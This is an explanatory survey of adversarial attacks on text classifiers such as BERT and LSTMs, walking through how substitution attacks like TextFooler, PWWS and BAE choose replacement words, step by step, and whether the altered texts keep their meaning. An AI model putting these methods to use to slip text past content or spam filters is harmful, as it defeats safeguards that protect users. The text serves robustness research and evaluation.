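# Semantic preservation and human validation of text adversarial examples

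## How attacks on text classifiers work and why meaning has to be checked

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. It computes a score for each category and returns the one with the highest score. Most classifiers of the last decade are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of texts that people have labelled. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered so that a classifier that was right about the original is wrong about the altered version. Researchers build adversarial examples to test how easily a change of wording makes a model misclassify a text, and a spammer could use the same methods to get past a filter.

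Whether the classifier is wrong about the altered text depends on the correct label for that text, which depends on what the text now means. Automatic attacks do not check the meaning. They reuse the original text's label, on the assumption that it is still correct. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption explicitly when it defines how its attacks score a text. Much of the dispute about text attacks is about whether the assumption holds.

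Most of the attacks date from 2018 to 2024. The models they target, called victim models, are usually convolutional networks, which respond to short runs of neighbouring words; LSTMs, which process a text word by word; and BERT, a larger network trained on a lot of unlabelled text before it is trained to classify. The reported success rates describe these older models, so they are much more dated than the question of whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

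### Why a text has no invisible change

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe for making one:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values and J is the model's error on it. The sign of the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the error, and the recipe moves every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints a well-known picture in which a network classifies a panda as a gibbon after a change that a viewer does not notice.

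An image attack of this kind only has to limit how much each pixel changes, without checking what the picture shows. If no pixel changes by more than ε, and ε is too small to see, people still see a panda and the original label is still correct.

Text has no equivalent of ε because pixel values are continuous but words are discrete, and no word lies a tiny step away from "best". An attacker can represent words as vectors and move the vectors, but the result may not match any word, as Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, accept that every change to a text is perceptible and add that replacing a single word can drastically alter a document's meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial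 Examples in Natural Language*, ask what an adversarial example in text could be, given that two different strings of words are never indistinguishable. Look-alike characters come closest to an invisible change, but readers can see when an attack replaces whole words.

The attacker therefore has to argue that the altered text, though visibly different, means the same as the original or at least has the same correct label. Otherwise, a change in the classifier's answer is no evidence of a mistake. Studies also set other conditions in varying combinations, such as correct grammar, few edits and a natural appearance.

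### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that reimplements 16 published attacks, describes every attack as a combination of four parts. The goal function determines from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded, which for a classifier usually means that the predicted label has changed. The transformation generates possible changes, such as replacing a word with a thesaurus entry. The constraints are yes-or-no tests that an altered text must pass before the attack can use it. The search method selects which permitted changes to try and how to combine them.

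Many constraints work by comparing vectors. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, often a few hundred, and a sentence encoder turns a whole text into one such list. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two of these vectors point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The attack's designer turns the score into a constraint by picking a threshold, the lowest score the test accepts.

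Attackers need a search method because there are usually too many possible altered texts to try them all. According to Yoo and colleagues, a text of W words with T possible replacements each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, so seven words with 50 replacements each yield almost 900 billion. A greedy search makes one substitution at a time, keeping the one that brings the text closest to fooling the model. A genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, favours those closest to fooling the model, combines their substitutions and adds new ones at random. Both can be used against a "black box", a model whose scores the attacker can see but whose inner workings are hidden.

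### A greedy attack on one sentence

*Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a positive film review: "It ranks among willams' best screen work" (misspelling in the original). TextFooler, the greedy attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), would process the sentence as follows.

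1. It deletes each word in turn, queries the model and records how far the score for "positive" drops. A large drop marks an important word. Suppose that the largest drop comes from deleting "best". The attack then strikes function words such as "it" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.
2. It looks up the words whose vectors lie closest to that of "best", at most 50 of them, and keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Suppose that "top" and "worst" are both on the list.
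3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech, which removes neither word. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, encodes the old and new sentences, and discards the candidate if their cosine similarity falls below a second threshold. Both new sentences share six of their seven words with the original, so both may pass.
4. It queries the model with every surviving version. If any of them changes the answer, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the score for "positive" the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

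For seven words this takes a few hundred queries at most.

In Zhou and colleagues' illustration, both replacements change the model's answer from positive to negative. "It ranks among willams' top screen work" is still praise, so the new answer is wrong and the attack has succeeded. "It ranks among willams' worst screen work" is a complaint, so "negative" is correct and the attack has failed. The goal function does not distinguish these cases because it only checks whether the new answer differs from the old label.

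| Replacement for "best" | Correct label now | Model's answer | Counted as a success by the goal function | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | positive | positive | no | no |
| top | positive | negative | yes | yes |
| worst | negative | negative | yes | no |
| worst | negative | positive | no | no |

In the bottom row, a model that still answers "positive" to "worst" is making a real error, but the attack does not count it because the answer has not changed.

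Such reversals also occur in practice. Zhou and colleagues show one review in which TextFooler changed "This is the greatest movie ever" to "This is the worst movie ever".

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which it finds a text that fools the model and passes the attack's own constraints. A replacement word that passes the constraints but changes the meaning, such as "worst", therefore raises the rate as much as one that preserves it, such as "top". Researchers normally attack only inputs that the model classified correctly. Some report the model's accuracy after the attack instead, which can be converted into the success rate. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86.0 to 11.5 per cent, so the attack succeeded on 1 − 11.5/86.0, or 86.6 per cent, of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

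### The attacks and datasets that recur

Seven attacks come up again and again in studies of meaning preservation.

- The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues (2018) draws replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie closer together and antonyms further apart, and uses a language model to drop words that suit the context badly.
- PWWS, by Ren and colleagues (2019), takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and ranks words by their importance combined with the gain from the best available replacement.
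- TextFooler (2019) pairs the greedy search described above with counter-fitted embeddings and the Universal Sentence Encoder, or USE.
- BERT-Attack, by Li and colleagues (2020), gets its replacements from BERT, which is a masked language model, trained to predict hidden words from the words around them.
- BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), also relies on BERT's predictions and can insert words as well as replace them.
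- CLARE (2020) uses RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to replace words, insert them or merge neighbouring ones.
- A2T, by Yoo and Qi (2021), ranks words by the victim model's gradients and takes replacements from counter-fitted embeddings, with the aim of producing adversarial examples for training.

Four datasets supply most of the texts. Movie Reviews (MR) has single sentences from film reviews, averaging about 20 words by Jin and colleagues' count. IMDB has whole film reviews averaging 215 words. Yelp has customer reviews averaging 152 words, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. AG News has short news items of about 43 words on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Length affects the share of a text that an attack has to change. Against an LSTM, TextFooler replaced 14.9 per cent of the words in the MR sentences and 5.1 per cent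 in the IMDB reviews.

### How a looser constraint raises the success rate

Yoo and colleagues point out that loosening the constraints on what counts as a valid example gives the search more altered texts to try, which makes it more likely that one of them fools the model. An attack's reported success rate can therefore rise even if its search has not improved.

Alzantot and colleagues let the first of these attacks change at most 20 per cent of the words in a film review, and remarked that a higher limit would bring more successes of lower average quality. Jin and colleagues measured this trade-off by switching off TextFooler's sentence-similarity check. BERT's accuracy on MR under attack dropped from 11.5 to 6.2 per cent, which lifts the success rate from 86.6 to about 93 per cent, and the attack needed fewer queries. Their examples also show worse substitutions without the check, such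 as "melrose place" becoming "melrose mise" instead of "melrose spot".

Morris and colleagues re-evaluated TextFooler and found that many of its outputs did not preserve meaning. They kept its greedy search but added a grammar checker and raised the similarity thresholds to levels derived from human ratings. Against BERT on MR, the search succeeded 91.1 per cent of the time under TextFooler's own constraints and 10.6 per cent under the stricter ones. When they removed the stricter constraints one at a time, success rose to 11.6 per cent without the grammar checker, 28.7 per cent without the sentence-similarity test and 52.9 per cent without the test on the similarity of the swapped words.

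Changing the search while holding the constraints fixed did far less. The genetic search reached 95.0 per cent under the loose constraints and 12.0 under the strict ones, a lead of between one and four points over the greedy search, at a cost of more than 40 times as many queries. This undercuts a comparison that had made TextFooler look like the better searcher. Jin and colleagues had reported 99.7 per cent success on IMDB against 97.0 for the genetic attack. Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage to leniency: by their account TextFooler accepts swapped words at a similarity of 0.5, where the genetic attack demands 0.75. (Jin and colleagues' own paper gives 0.7.)

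Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern with more search methods. They ran ten variants against BERT on MR, including one that replaced words in random order. When replacements had to be close neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, all ten succeeded between 17.0 and 21.8 per cent of the time. Plain greedy search succeeded 20.6 per cent of the time under that constraint, and 78.6 per cent when replacements came from HowNet, another lexical database, with no minimum similarity between the swapped words. The source of the words and the constraint both changed in that comparison, so the increase can't be attributed to the constraint alone, but it can't be due to the search method, which stayed the same.

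Researchers still publish comparisons that mix the effects of the search method and the constraints. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a genetic attack that does not constrain part of speech or semantic similarity. The attack cut a convolutional network's accuracy on MR from 76.8 to 5.8 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent under BAE and 44.3 per cent under A2T. It also changed 21 per cent of the words, while the other two changed 13 or 14 per cent. Because the new attack differs from BAE and A2T in both its constraints and its search method, these figures do not show how much the genetic search contributed.

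Singh and colleagues report average USE scores as a measure of similarity in meaning, but their printed examples show that a high average can hide changes in meaning. When A2T attacked BERT on AG News, the altered items scored an average of 0.91 against their originals. One of those items moves a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday. A topic classifier should still give it the same label, but it now reports the wrong day.

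## What makes an altered text a valid adversarial example

In the ideal case, an attack on a text classifier succeeds when the model changes its answer and a competent human reader would not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, represent that reader by a function O, the labelling oracle. It returns the true label of any input, or a "garbage" label for an input that nobody could classify. Their paper deals with images, but the definitions carry over to text. If f is the model, x the original text and x′ the altered one, an ideal adversarial example satisfies:

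- f(x) = O(x): the model is right about the original.
- O(x′) = O(x): the reader gives both texts the same label.
- f(x′) ≠ f(x): the model gives them different labels.

It follows that f(x′) ≠ O(x′), so the model is wrong about the altered text.

An attack cannot compute O, so someone has to ask people, who make mistakes even on unaltered texts. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked programs that answer questions about a paragraph, and had three crowdworkers answer the same questions. They scored the crowdworkers' majority answers by F1, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the right one, up to 100. The crowdworkers scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 on paragraphs with one added distracting sentence, so the added sentence lowered their score by 3.4 points. Without the score on the originals,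 the attack would have seemed responsible for the full 10.8 points they fell short of 100.

### Why no distance can replace the reader

Image attacks avoid the need for human judgments by limiting the size of the change. They assume that O(x′) = O(x) whenever the distance between x and x′ is at most ε. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) also uses distance to define an adversarial example, as the input nearest to x that the model labels differently, but notes that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences.

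Counting changed words does not work as a test of whether an altered text is a valid adversarial example. Inserting "not" into the review "The film is good" takes one edit and reverses the verdict. Changing the review to "I loved every minute of it" keeps the verdict but takes six edits, because the two sentences share no words. Any limit high enough to allow the paraphrase therefore also allows the negation.

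A more sophisticated distance would still face a more general problem. Tramèr and colleagues say that a distance is aligned with the oracle if every input lies closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance and one labelled text from each category, one could classify any new text by giving it the label of the nearest labelled text. This would never produce an error, because alignment guarantees that the two texts have the same label. The result applies to any measure of similarity, including the cosine similarity between two sentence vectors.

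A filter can still be useful if it cautiously accepts only changes that are almost certain to be harmless and rejects everything else, including most good paraphrases. But a low attack success rate then becomes hard to interpret, because the filter may have rejected the texts that would have fooled the model. Morris and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about BERT to synonym substitution, and leave open how well the model would withstand paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning and grammar.

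### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues define an adversarial example without mentioning a reader. For a model F and an original x that F classifies correctly, it is an altered text x′ for which all of the following are true:

G(F, x′), C₁(x, x′), C₂(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′)

G is the attack's goal function, and each C is one of the attack's constraints. For a classifier, the goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). Morris and colleagues sort the constraints into four kinds, building on a scheme that Gilmer and colleagues proposed in 2018 for adversarial examples in general. They illustrate each kind by altering Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" in a way that violates it.

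| Constraint | Line that violates it | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The meaning is different. |
| Grammaticality | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The verb form is wrong. |
| Overlap | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ. |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | "Gonna" looks out of place beside "thee". |

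The constraints are independent. "Compares" keeps the meaning but is ungrammatical. "Gonna" keeps the meaning and is acceptable informal grammar, but it was first recorded in 1806, so a reader may suspect that someone has altered the line. Suspicion also depends on the setting, because a sentence that seems normal in a young child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

Some of the texts TextFooler generated to attack BERT violate the requirements for a valid adversarial example. It changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but odd enough to arouse suspicion. In another review it replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike", which changes the opinion of the film that the review expresses.

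Different attacks aim to satisfy different constraints. In Morris and colleagues' classification, attacks that misspell words give up grammaticality, attacks that paraphrase whole sentences give up overlap, and synonym attacks aim for all four constraints. Definitions also differ between papers. Jin and colleagues require that people still give the text the same label, that it keep the original meaning, and that it read as natural, grammatical language. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, use "validity" to mean only that the text keeps its class label, and treat a natural appearance as a separate property. The same text can therefore be valid in one paper and invalid in another, even if readers interpret it the same way.

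### Same meaning and same label

None of the four kinds of constraint applies to the reader's label itself. Morris and colleagues rely on the semantic constraint to preserve it, reasoning that the correct output stays the same as long as the meaning does. But they also give a counterexample, in which the task is to sort passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its older synonym "wherefore" may keep a passage's meaning but change its correct label from Modern to Early Modern. Preserving meaning is therefore enough to preserve labels that depend only on what a text says, as sentiment and topic mostly do, but not labels that depend on how the text says it, such as date, dialect or authorship.

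An unchanged label also doesn't show that the meaning is unchanged, because labels are coarse and most of a text's meaning can change without affecting them. Replacing "summer's day" with "winter's day" changes what the line means, but the line is still Early Modern English, and a program that separates poems from news reports should still classify it as a poem.

Jia and Liang built their attack on this second kind of case. Because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, they left the existing sentences unchanged and added one at the end of the paragraph that did not contradict the correct answer. In one example, the paragraph describes John Elway winning Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in that game. The added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." Strictly, this changes the paragraph's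 meaning, but the correct answer is still John Elway. The system under attack changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Added sentences of this kind cut the average F1 score across sixteen systems from 75.4 to 36.4. A rule that required the same meaning would have excluded all of these examples, although they expose real mistakes.

To show that a classifier has made a mistake, a researcher needs the altered text to keep its original label. Preserving meaning is a substitute for this requirement, but it rejects valid examples like Jia and Liang's and can accept invalid ones in tasks that depend on wording. It is practical because the same test works for every task. Meaning also matters in its own right to an attacker who wants to convey a particular message.

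Zhou and colleagues use both ideas at once. Their formula counts an attack as successful if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and C(x′, x) ≥ ε

where C scores how consistent the two texts are in meaning and ε is a threshold. They accompany it with a truth table much like the one shown earlier for "top" and "worst", in which an example is valid if its correct label has not changed. By the formula, a text like "winter's day" fails if its score for meaning is too low. By the truth table, it passes whenever its label survives.

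The formula and the table also define misclassification differently. The formula requires the model's answer to differ from its answer to the original text, while the table requires it to differ from the correct label of the altered text. These definitions give different results only when the alteration changes the correct label, as when "worst" replaces "best". The formula then counts a switch to "negative" as a misclassification, and the table counts an unchanged "positive" as one. Neither is a successful attack by Zhou and colleagues' definition, because the change in the correct label makes the example invalid.

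### Meaning kept in the source and lost in the translation

A translation model has no label to preserve, because one sentence has many good translations and a bad one may be only partly wrong. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) therefore replace the yes-or-no conditions with measures of how much meaning is kept or lost. An attack should preserve the meaning of the input sentence and destroy the meaning of its translation. They point out that without the first requirement, "he's very friendly" would count as an acceptable alteration of "he's very adversarial".

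Their criterion needs a score s for the similarity of two sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let y be a human reference translation, y_M the model's translation of the original sentence x, and ŷ_M its translation of the altered sentence x′. The loss in the translation is

d = [s(y, y_M) − s(y, ŷ_M)] / s(y, y_M)

or 0 if the altered sentence gets a translation at least as close to the reference. The division turns the loss into a share of the original score, so that language pairs that are hard to translate can be compared with easy ones. The attack's success is

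S = s(x, x′) + d

and the attack counts as successful if S is greater than 1. That is the same as requiring d > 1 − s(x, x′), which means that the translation has lost a larger share of its meaning than the source has.

In one example, the attack misspelled three words of a French sentence, turning "directement" into "dierctement", "engageant" into "engagaent" and "Ils" into "Ilss". The reference translation is "They plow it right back into filing more troll lawsuits." The model's translation of the original sentence was clumsy but recognisable, while its translation of the misspelled sentence was only ".. de plus." The two French sentences had a similarity of 0.81 and the translation lost 0.84 of its score, which add up to S = 1.65.

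The criterion can reverse the ranking of attacks. Michel and colleagues compared three ways of changing three words, and the reversal appears in the figures for one French-to-English model, a word-level LSTM. The last column is the sum of the two averages.

| Permitted replacement | Similarity of source | Loss in translation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 |
| One of the ten nearest words by embedding | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 |
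| The same word with letters swapped | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 |

Unrestricted replacement damaged the translation most, but letter-swapping scored higher when preservation of the source's meaning was also counted. The total for unrestricted replacement was 0.999 before rounding, just below the success threshold of 1. Only letter-swapping had an average above 1 consistently across models and language pairs.

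A drawback of using a sum is that heavy damage to the translation can make up for heavy damage to the source. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and using S only where a single figure is necessary. They suggest that the framework could also cover classifiers if a changed label counted as a total loss and the threshold for success were different. The threshold would have to change because, if every changed label gives d = 1, S exceeds 1 for any source similarity above zero, and replacing "best" with "worst" would pass. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.8 would amount to requiring a source similarity above 0.8, an ordinary constraint of the kind TextFooler already uses.

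Whether an altered text counts as a valid adversarial example depends on the similarity score. Michel and colleagues treated human judgement as the standard and asked annotators to rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different in meaning, or one of them meaningless) to 5 (essentially the same meaning, both well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled disagreements. Annotators rated 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations. The researchers then used Pearson's correlation (1 for a perfect linear match, 0 for none) to measure how closely three automatic metrics followed the ratings.

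| Metric | What it compares | French sources | English translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | exact words and sequences of words | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | words, including stems and synonyms | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | sequences of characters | 0.586 | 0.497 |

ChrF correlated best with the ratings, though its lead over METEOR was statistically significant only in French, and Michel and colleagues used it for the figures above. Even a correlation of 0.586 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was only 0.383 for the letter-swapped sentences, so chrF is least reliable for the method that ranks highest under the criterion. And because chrF compares characters, inserting "not" barely lowers the score.

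The score can be misleading, as in one of the attacks that Michel and colleagues list as unsuccessful. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which a French reader would still understand, and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." The translation lost the month, yet the measured loss is zero, probably because the reference begins with "This is". The short French sentence scores only 0.54 for similarity because two pairs of letters were swapped. A person comparing the four sentences would probably call the attack a success.

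### When the meaning changes and the answer does not

Most attacks exploit a model's oversensitivity to harmless changes. A model that answers "positive" to both "best" and "worst" makes the opposite mistake, and Jia and Liang call such a model overly stable. They illustrate the problem with two sentences, one about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 and the other about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. The sentences look alike but state different facts, and a model that matches words may treat them as equivalent.

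Tramèr and colleagues give this error a formal definition. An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered input x′ within distance ε of x for which

f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x)

and to which the reader can still assign a proper label. The limit on distance matters, since without it any ordinary input that the model gets wrong would qualify.

Training a model to keep its answer under harmless changes can also make it keep its answer when the correct label changes. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep its answer whenever an input changes by no more than some limit. For "The film is good", the smallest change that reverses the label is one word. If the limit is one word or more, the model learns to call "The film is not good" positive. If the limit is lower, the model gets no protection against harmless changes, such as the paraphrase "I loved every minute of it". No limit avoids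 both problems, because the paraphrase is further from the original than the negation is. The same problem arises whenever a change that readers consider harmless is larger, by the chosen measure of distance, than one that they think reverses the label.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, not on text. They altered digits to look like other digits and asked 40 people to label the results, counting a label as changed if at least 70 per cent agreed on a new one. One of the models was mathematically guaranteed to classify at least 87 per cent of test images correctly as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4, where 1 is the difference between black and white. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, the model gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, consistent with the guarantee, but that label was often no longer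 correct, and the model's labels matched the human ones only 63 per cent of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, they matched 12 per cent of the time.

Models with defences also did worse than a model without any. In a test that changed only a few pixels, the undefended network's output matched people's labels on 80 per cent of the images whose label had changed. The outputs of five networks designed or trained to resist small changes matched on 27 to 58 per cent.

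In text, adversarial training can go wrong in a similar way, because it usually keeps the original answer for the altered input. If an attack has changed "best" to "worst", the model learns that "worst" is praise. Michel and colleagues found signs of this in translation. When they trained a French-to-English model only on sentences with unrestricted replacements, its chrF score on normal sentences fell from 55.7 to 53.4. Training on letter-swapped sentences left it at 55.6. They think the score probably fell because the original translations no longer matched the altered sentences. The drop almost disappeared when the original sentences carried half the weight in training.

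In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020), Welbl, Minervini and colleagues looked directly for the reverse error. They attacked a BERT model trained on SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which some questions have no answer. The attack swaps names in a question for other names, or words for others of the same part of speech, until the model gives its original answer with higher probability than before. The model correctly answered "San Mateo" with 98 per cent probability when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed after a Spanish attack. It gave the same answer with 99 per cent probability when asked "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?"

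The attack succeeded on more than half of the questions when it replaced names and on up to 95 per cent when it replaced other words. However, its altered questions are not always valid, because they must change the correct answer, whereas a synonym attack must preserve it. When Welbl and colleagues inspected a sample of successes by hand, 84 per cent of the name replacements and 51 per cent of the other replacements were well-formed questions that had a different answer or none. Most of the rest were ungrammatical or incoherent, but 5 per cent of the name replacements and 15 per cent of the other replacements still had the same answer.

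Welbl and colleagues then added randomly altered questions to the training data with the label "no answer". The success rate of the name attack fell from 54.7 to 18.9 per cent. The model's F1 score rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable questions but fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable ones, which is consistent with the model having become too ready to decline. Training instead on questions that the attack had specifically selected reduced the success rate only to 28.3 per cent, but left the score on answerable questions at 76.4.

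The model trained on random alterations also improved on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, from 66.0 to 70.3, but this is weak evidence against a trade-off between the two kinds of error. Welbl and colleagues class those sentences among the alterations that preserve meaning, and under that classification the improvement would suggest that both kinds of error had decreased together. However, Jia and Liang designed the sentences to catch overly stable models, which confuse a sentence about Jeff Dean with one about John Elway. A model that has learned to notice when a question names the wrong person should therefore do better on them.

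## Replacement words from WordNet, word embeddings and masked language models

A substitution attack can only use words on its list of candidates, so the list is its first safeguard against changing the meaning of a text. If every candidate for "best" meant the same as "best", later checks on meaning would have few substitutions to reject. Attacks compile the list in four main ways.

| Source of candidates | What goes in | What comes out | Assumption | Attacks |
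|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | the word | its listed synonyms | listed synonyms can replace each other | PWWS |
| Counter-fitted embeddings | the word | the words with the nearest vectors | words with similar vectors have similar meanings | genetic attack, TextFooler, A2T |
| Masked prediction | the sentence with the word hidden | the most probable words for the gap | a word that fits the gap has a similar meaning | BAE, CLARE |
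| Reconstruction | the whole sentence | the most probable words at that position | a model that sees the word predicts similar ones | BERT-Attack |

WordNet and word embeddings each give a word the same candidate replacements whatever sentence it appears in. In the two methods that use a masked language model, the candidates also depend on the surrounding words, so they vary from sentence to sentence.

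### Synonyms in the wrong sense

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools the synonyms of all the senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate this problem using the film review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", and its only WordNet synonym in that sense is "commend". The verb can also mean "push for something", as when a travel agent recommends that people stay at home, and WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" as synonyms in that sense. PWWS therefore has three candidates for the review, but only "commend" comes from the right sense.

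The results can be much stranger than "I highly urge it". PWWS changed the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". "Bailiwick" is a synonym of the noun "study", in the sense of a field of study, but the headline uses "study" as a verb. In the next line, "A company" became "amp company", presumably because A is also the symbol for the ampere.

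### Why embeddings place opposites together

Word embeddings are vectors that programs learn from large collections of text by recording which words occur in which contexts. They rely on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. But opposites also appear in similar contexts. For example, "expensive" and "inexpensive" can describe a hotel in otherwise identical sentences, so a program that learns only from contexts gives them similar vectors. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". The five nearest neighbours of "east" are all other compass directions, with "west" first.

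Counter-fitting, their method of correcting this, adjusts finished vectors to reduce a penalty with three terms. The terms use the distance d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w), which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A prime marks a vector after the adjustment.

The first term pushes antonyms apart. It is a sum over all pairs in a list of antonyms:

AR = Σ max(0, δ − d(u′, w′)), with δ = 1

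If the vectors for "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine similarity of 0.7, their distance is 0.3 and the pair adds 0.7 to the penalty. The pair adds nothing once the vectors are at right angles.

The second term pulls synonyms together, and is a sum over a list of synonyms:

SA = Σ max(0, d(u′, w′) − γ), with γ = 0

A synonym pair that also starts at a similarity of 0.7 adds 0.3 to the penalty, and this contribution falls to zero only when the two vectors point in the same direction.

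The third term preserves the old neighbourhoods. For every word i, it looks at each word j that lay within a distance of 0.2 in the original embeddings:

VSP = Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, d(vᵢ′, vⱼ′) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ))

If the distance between two neighbours grows from 0.10 to 0.25, this term adds 0.15 to the loss, and it adds nothing if they move closer together. Without it, a word could move towards its listed synonyms and away from all the neighbours that aren't on any list. Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight, and the whole adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop.

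After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Mrkšić and colleagues also compared the vectors' ranking of word pairs by similarity with the human ranking in SimLex-999. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, whose counter-fitted version the attacks use. A single annotator's ranking had an average correlation of 0.78 with the combined human ranking.

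This makes the vectors a better measure of similarity, but a word's neighbours are still not all synonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues had 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, so the average word belonged to fewer than one pair. TextFooler retrieves 50 neighbours for each word, so most of them must come from the original embeddings or from indirect effects of the adjustment.

Words that are related but neither synonyms nor opposites are especially difficult to handle. After counter-fitting, the vectors still ranked pairs such as "dinner" and "breakfast" or "groom" and "bride" as far more similar than people did. When Mrkšić and colleagues adapted the vectors to a program that helps users find restaurants, they had to add pairs such as "Chinese" and "Indian" to the list of antonyms. TextFooler uses general-purpose vectors without such additions. In one news item, it changed "arthritis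 patients in Singapore" to "bursitis patients in Malaysia".

Some attacks still do without counter-fitting. The genetic attack that Singh and colleagues published in 2026 draws its replacement words from GloVe embeddings.

### The minimum similarity between two words

If an attack takes a fixed number of a word's nearest neighbours, such as fifty, some of them may still be far from the word in the embedding space. Attacks that use counter-fitted embeddings therefore also set a minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement.

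| Attack | Neighbours considered | Lowest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 8 | 0.75 |
| A2T | 20 | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | 50 | 0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in the code |

For the genetic attack, Morris and colleagues list a maximum squared distance of 0.5 between the two vectors. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(u, v), so this limit is the same as a minimum cosine of 0.75.

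TextFooler's paper and program use different cosine thresholds. Jin and colleagues chose 0.7 to balance variety and similarity, but TextAttack's developers note in their source code that TextFooler's released code and some tests point to 0.5, the value TextAttack uses. The difference matters because counter-fitting aims for a cosine of 1 between synonyms and 0 between antonyms, and 0.5 is halfway between the two.

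PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE set no threshold of this kind.

### Words predicted from the sentence

Word embeddings ignore context because each word has only one vector. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor". The neighbours of "poor" may include "broke", which can describe a person but not service, whereas "terrible" would fit the sentence. Their attack therefore masks the word and uses BERT's 50 most probable predictions for the gap as candidates.

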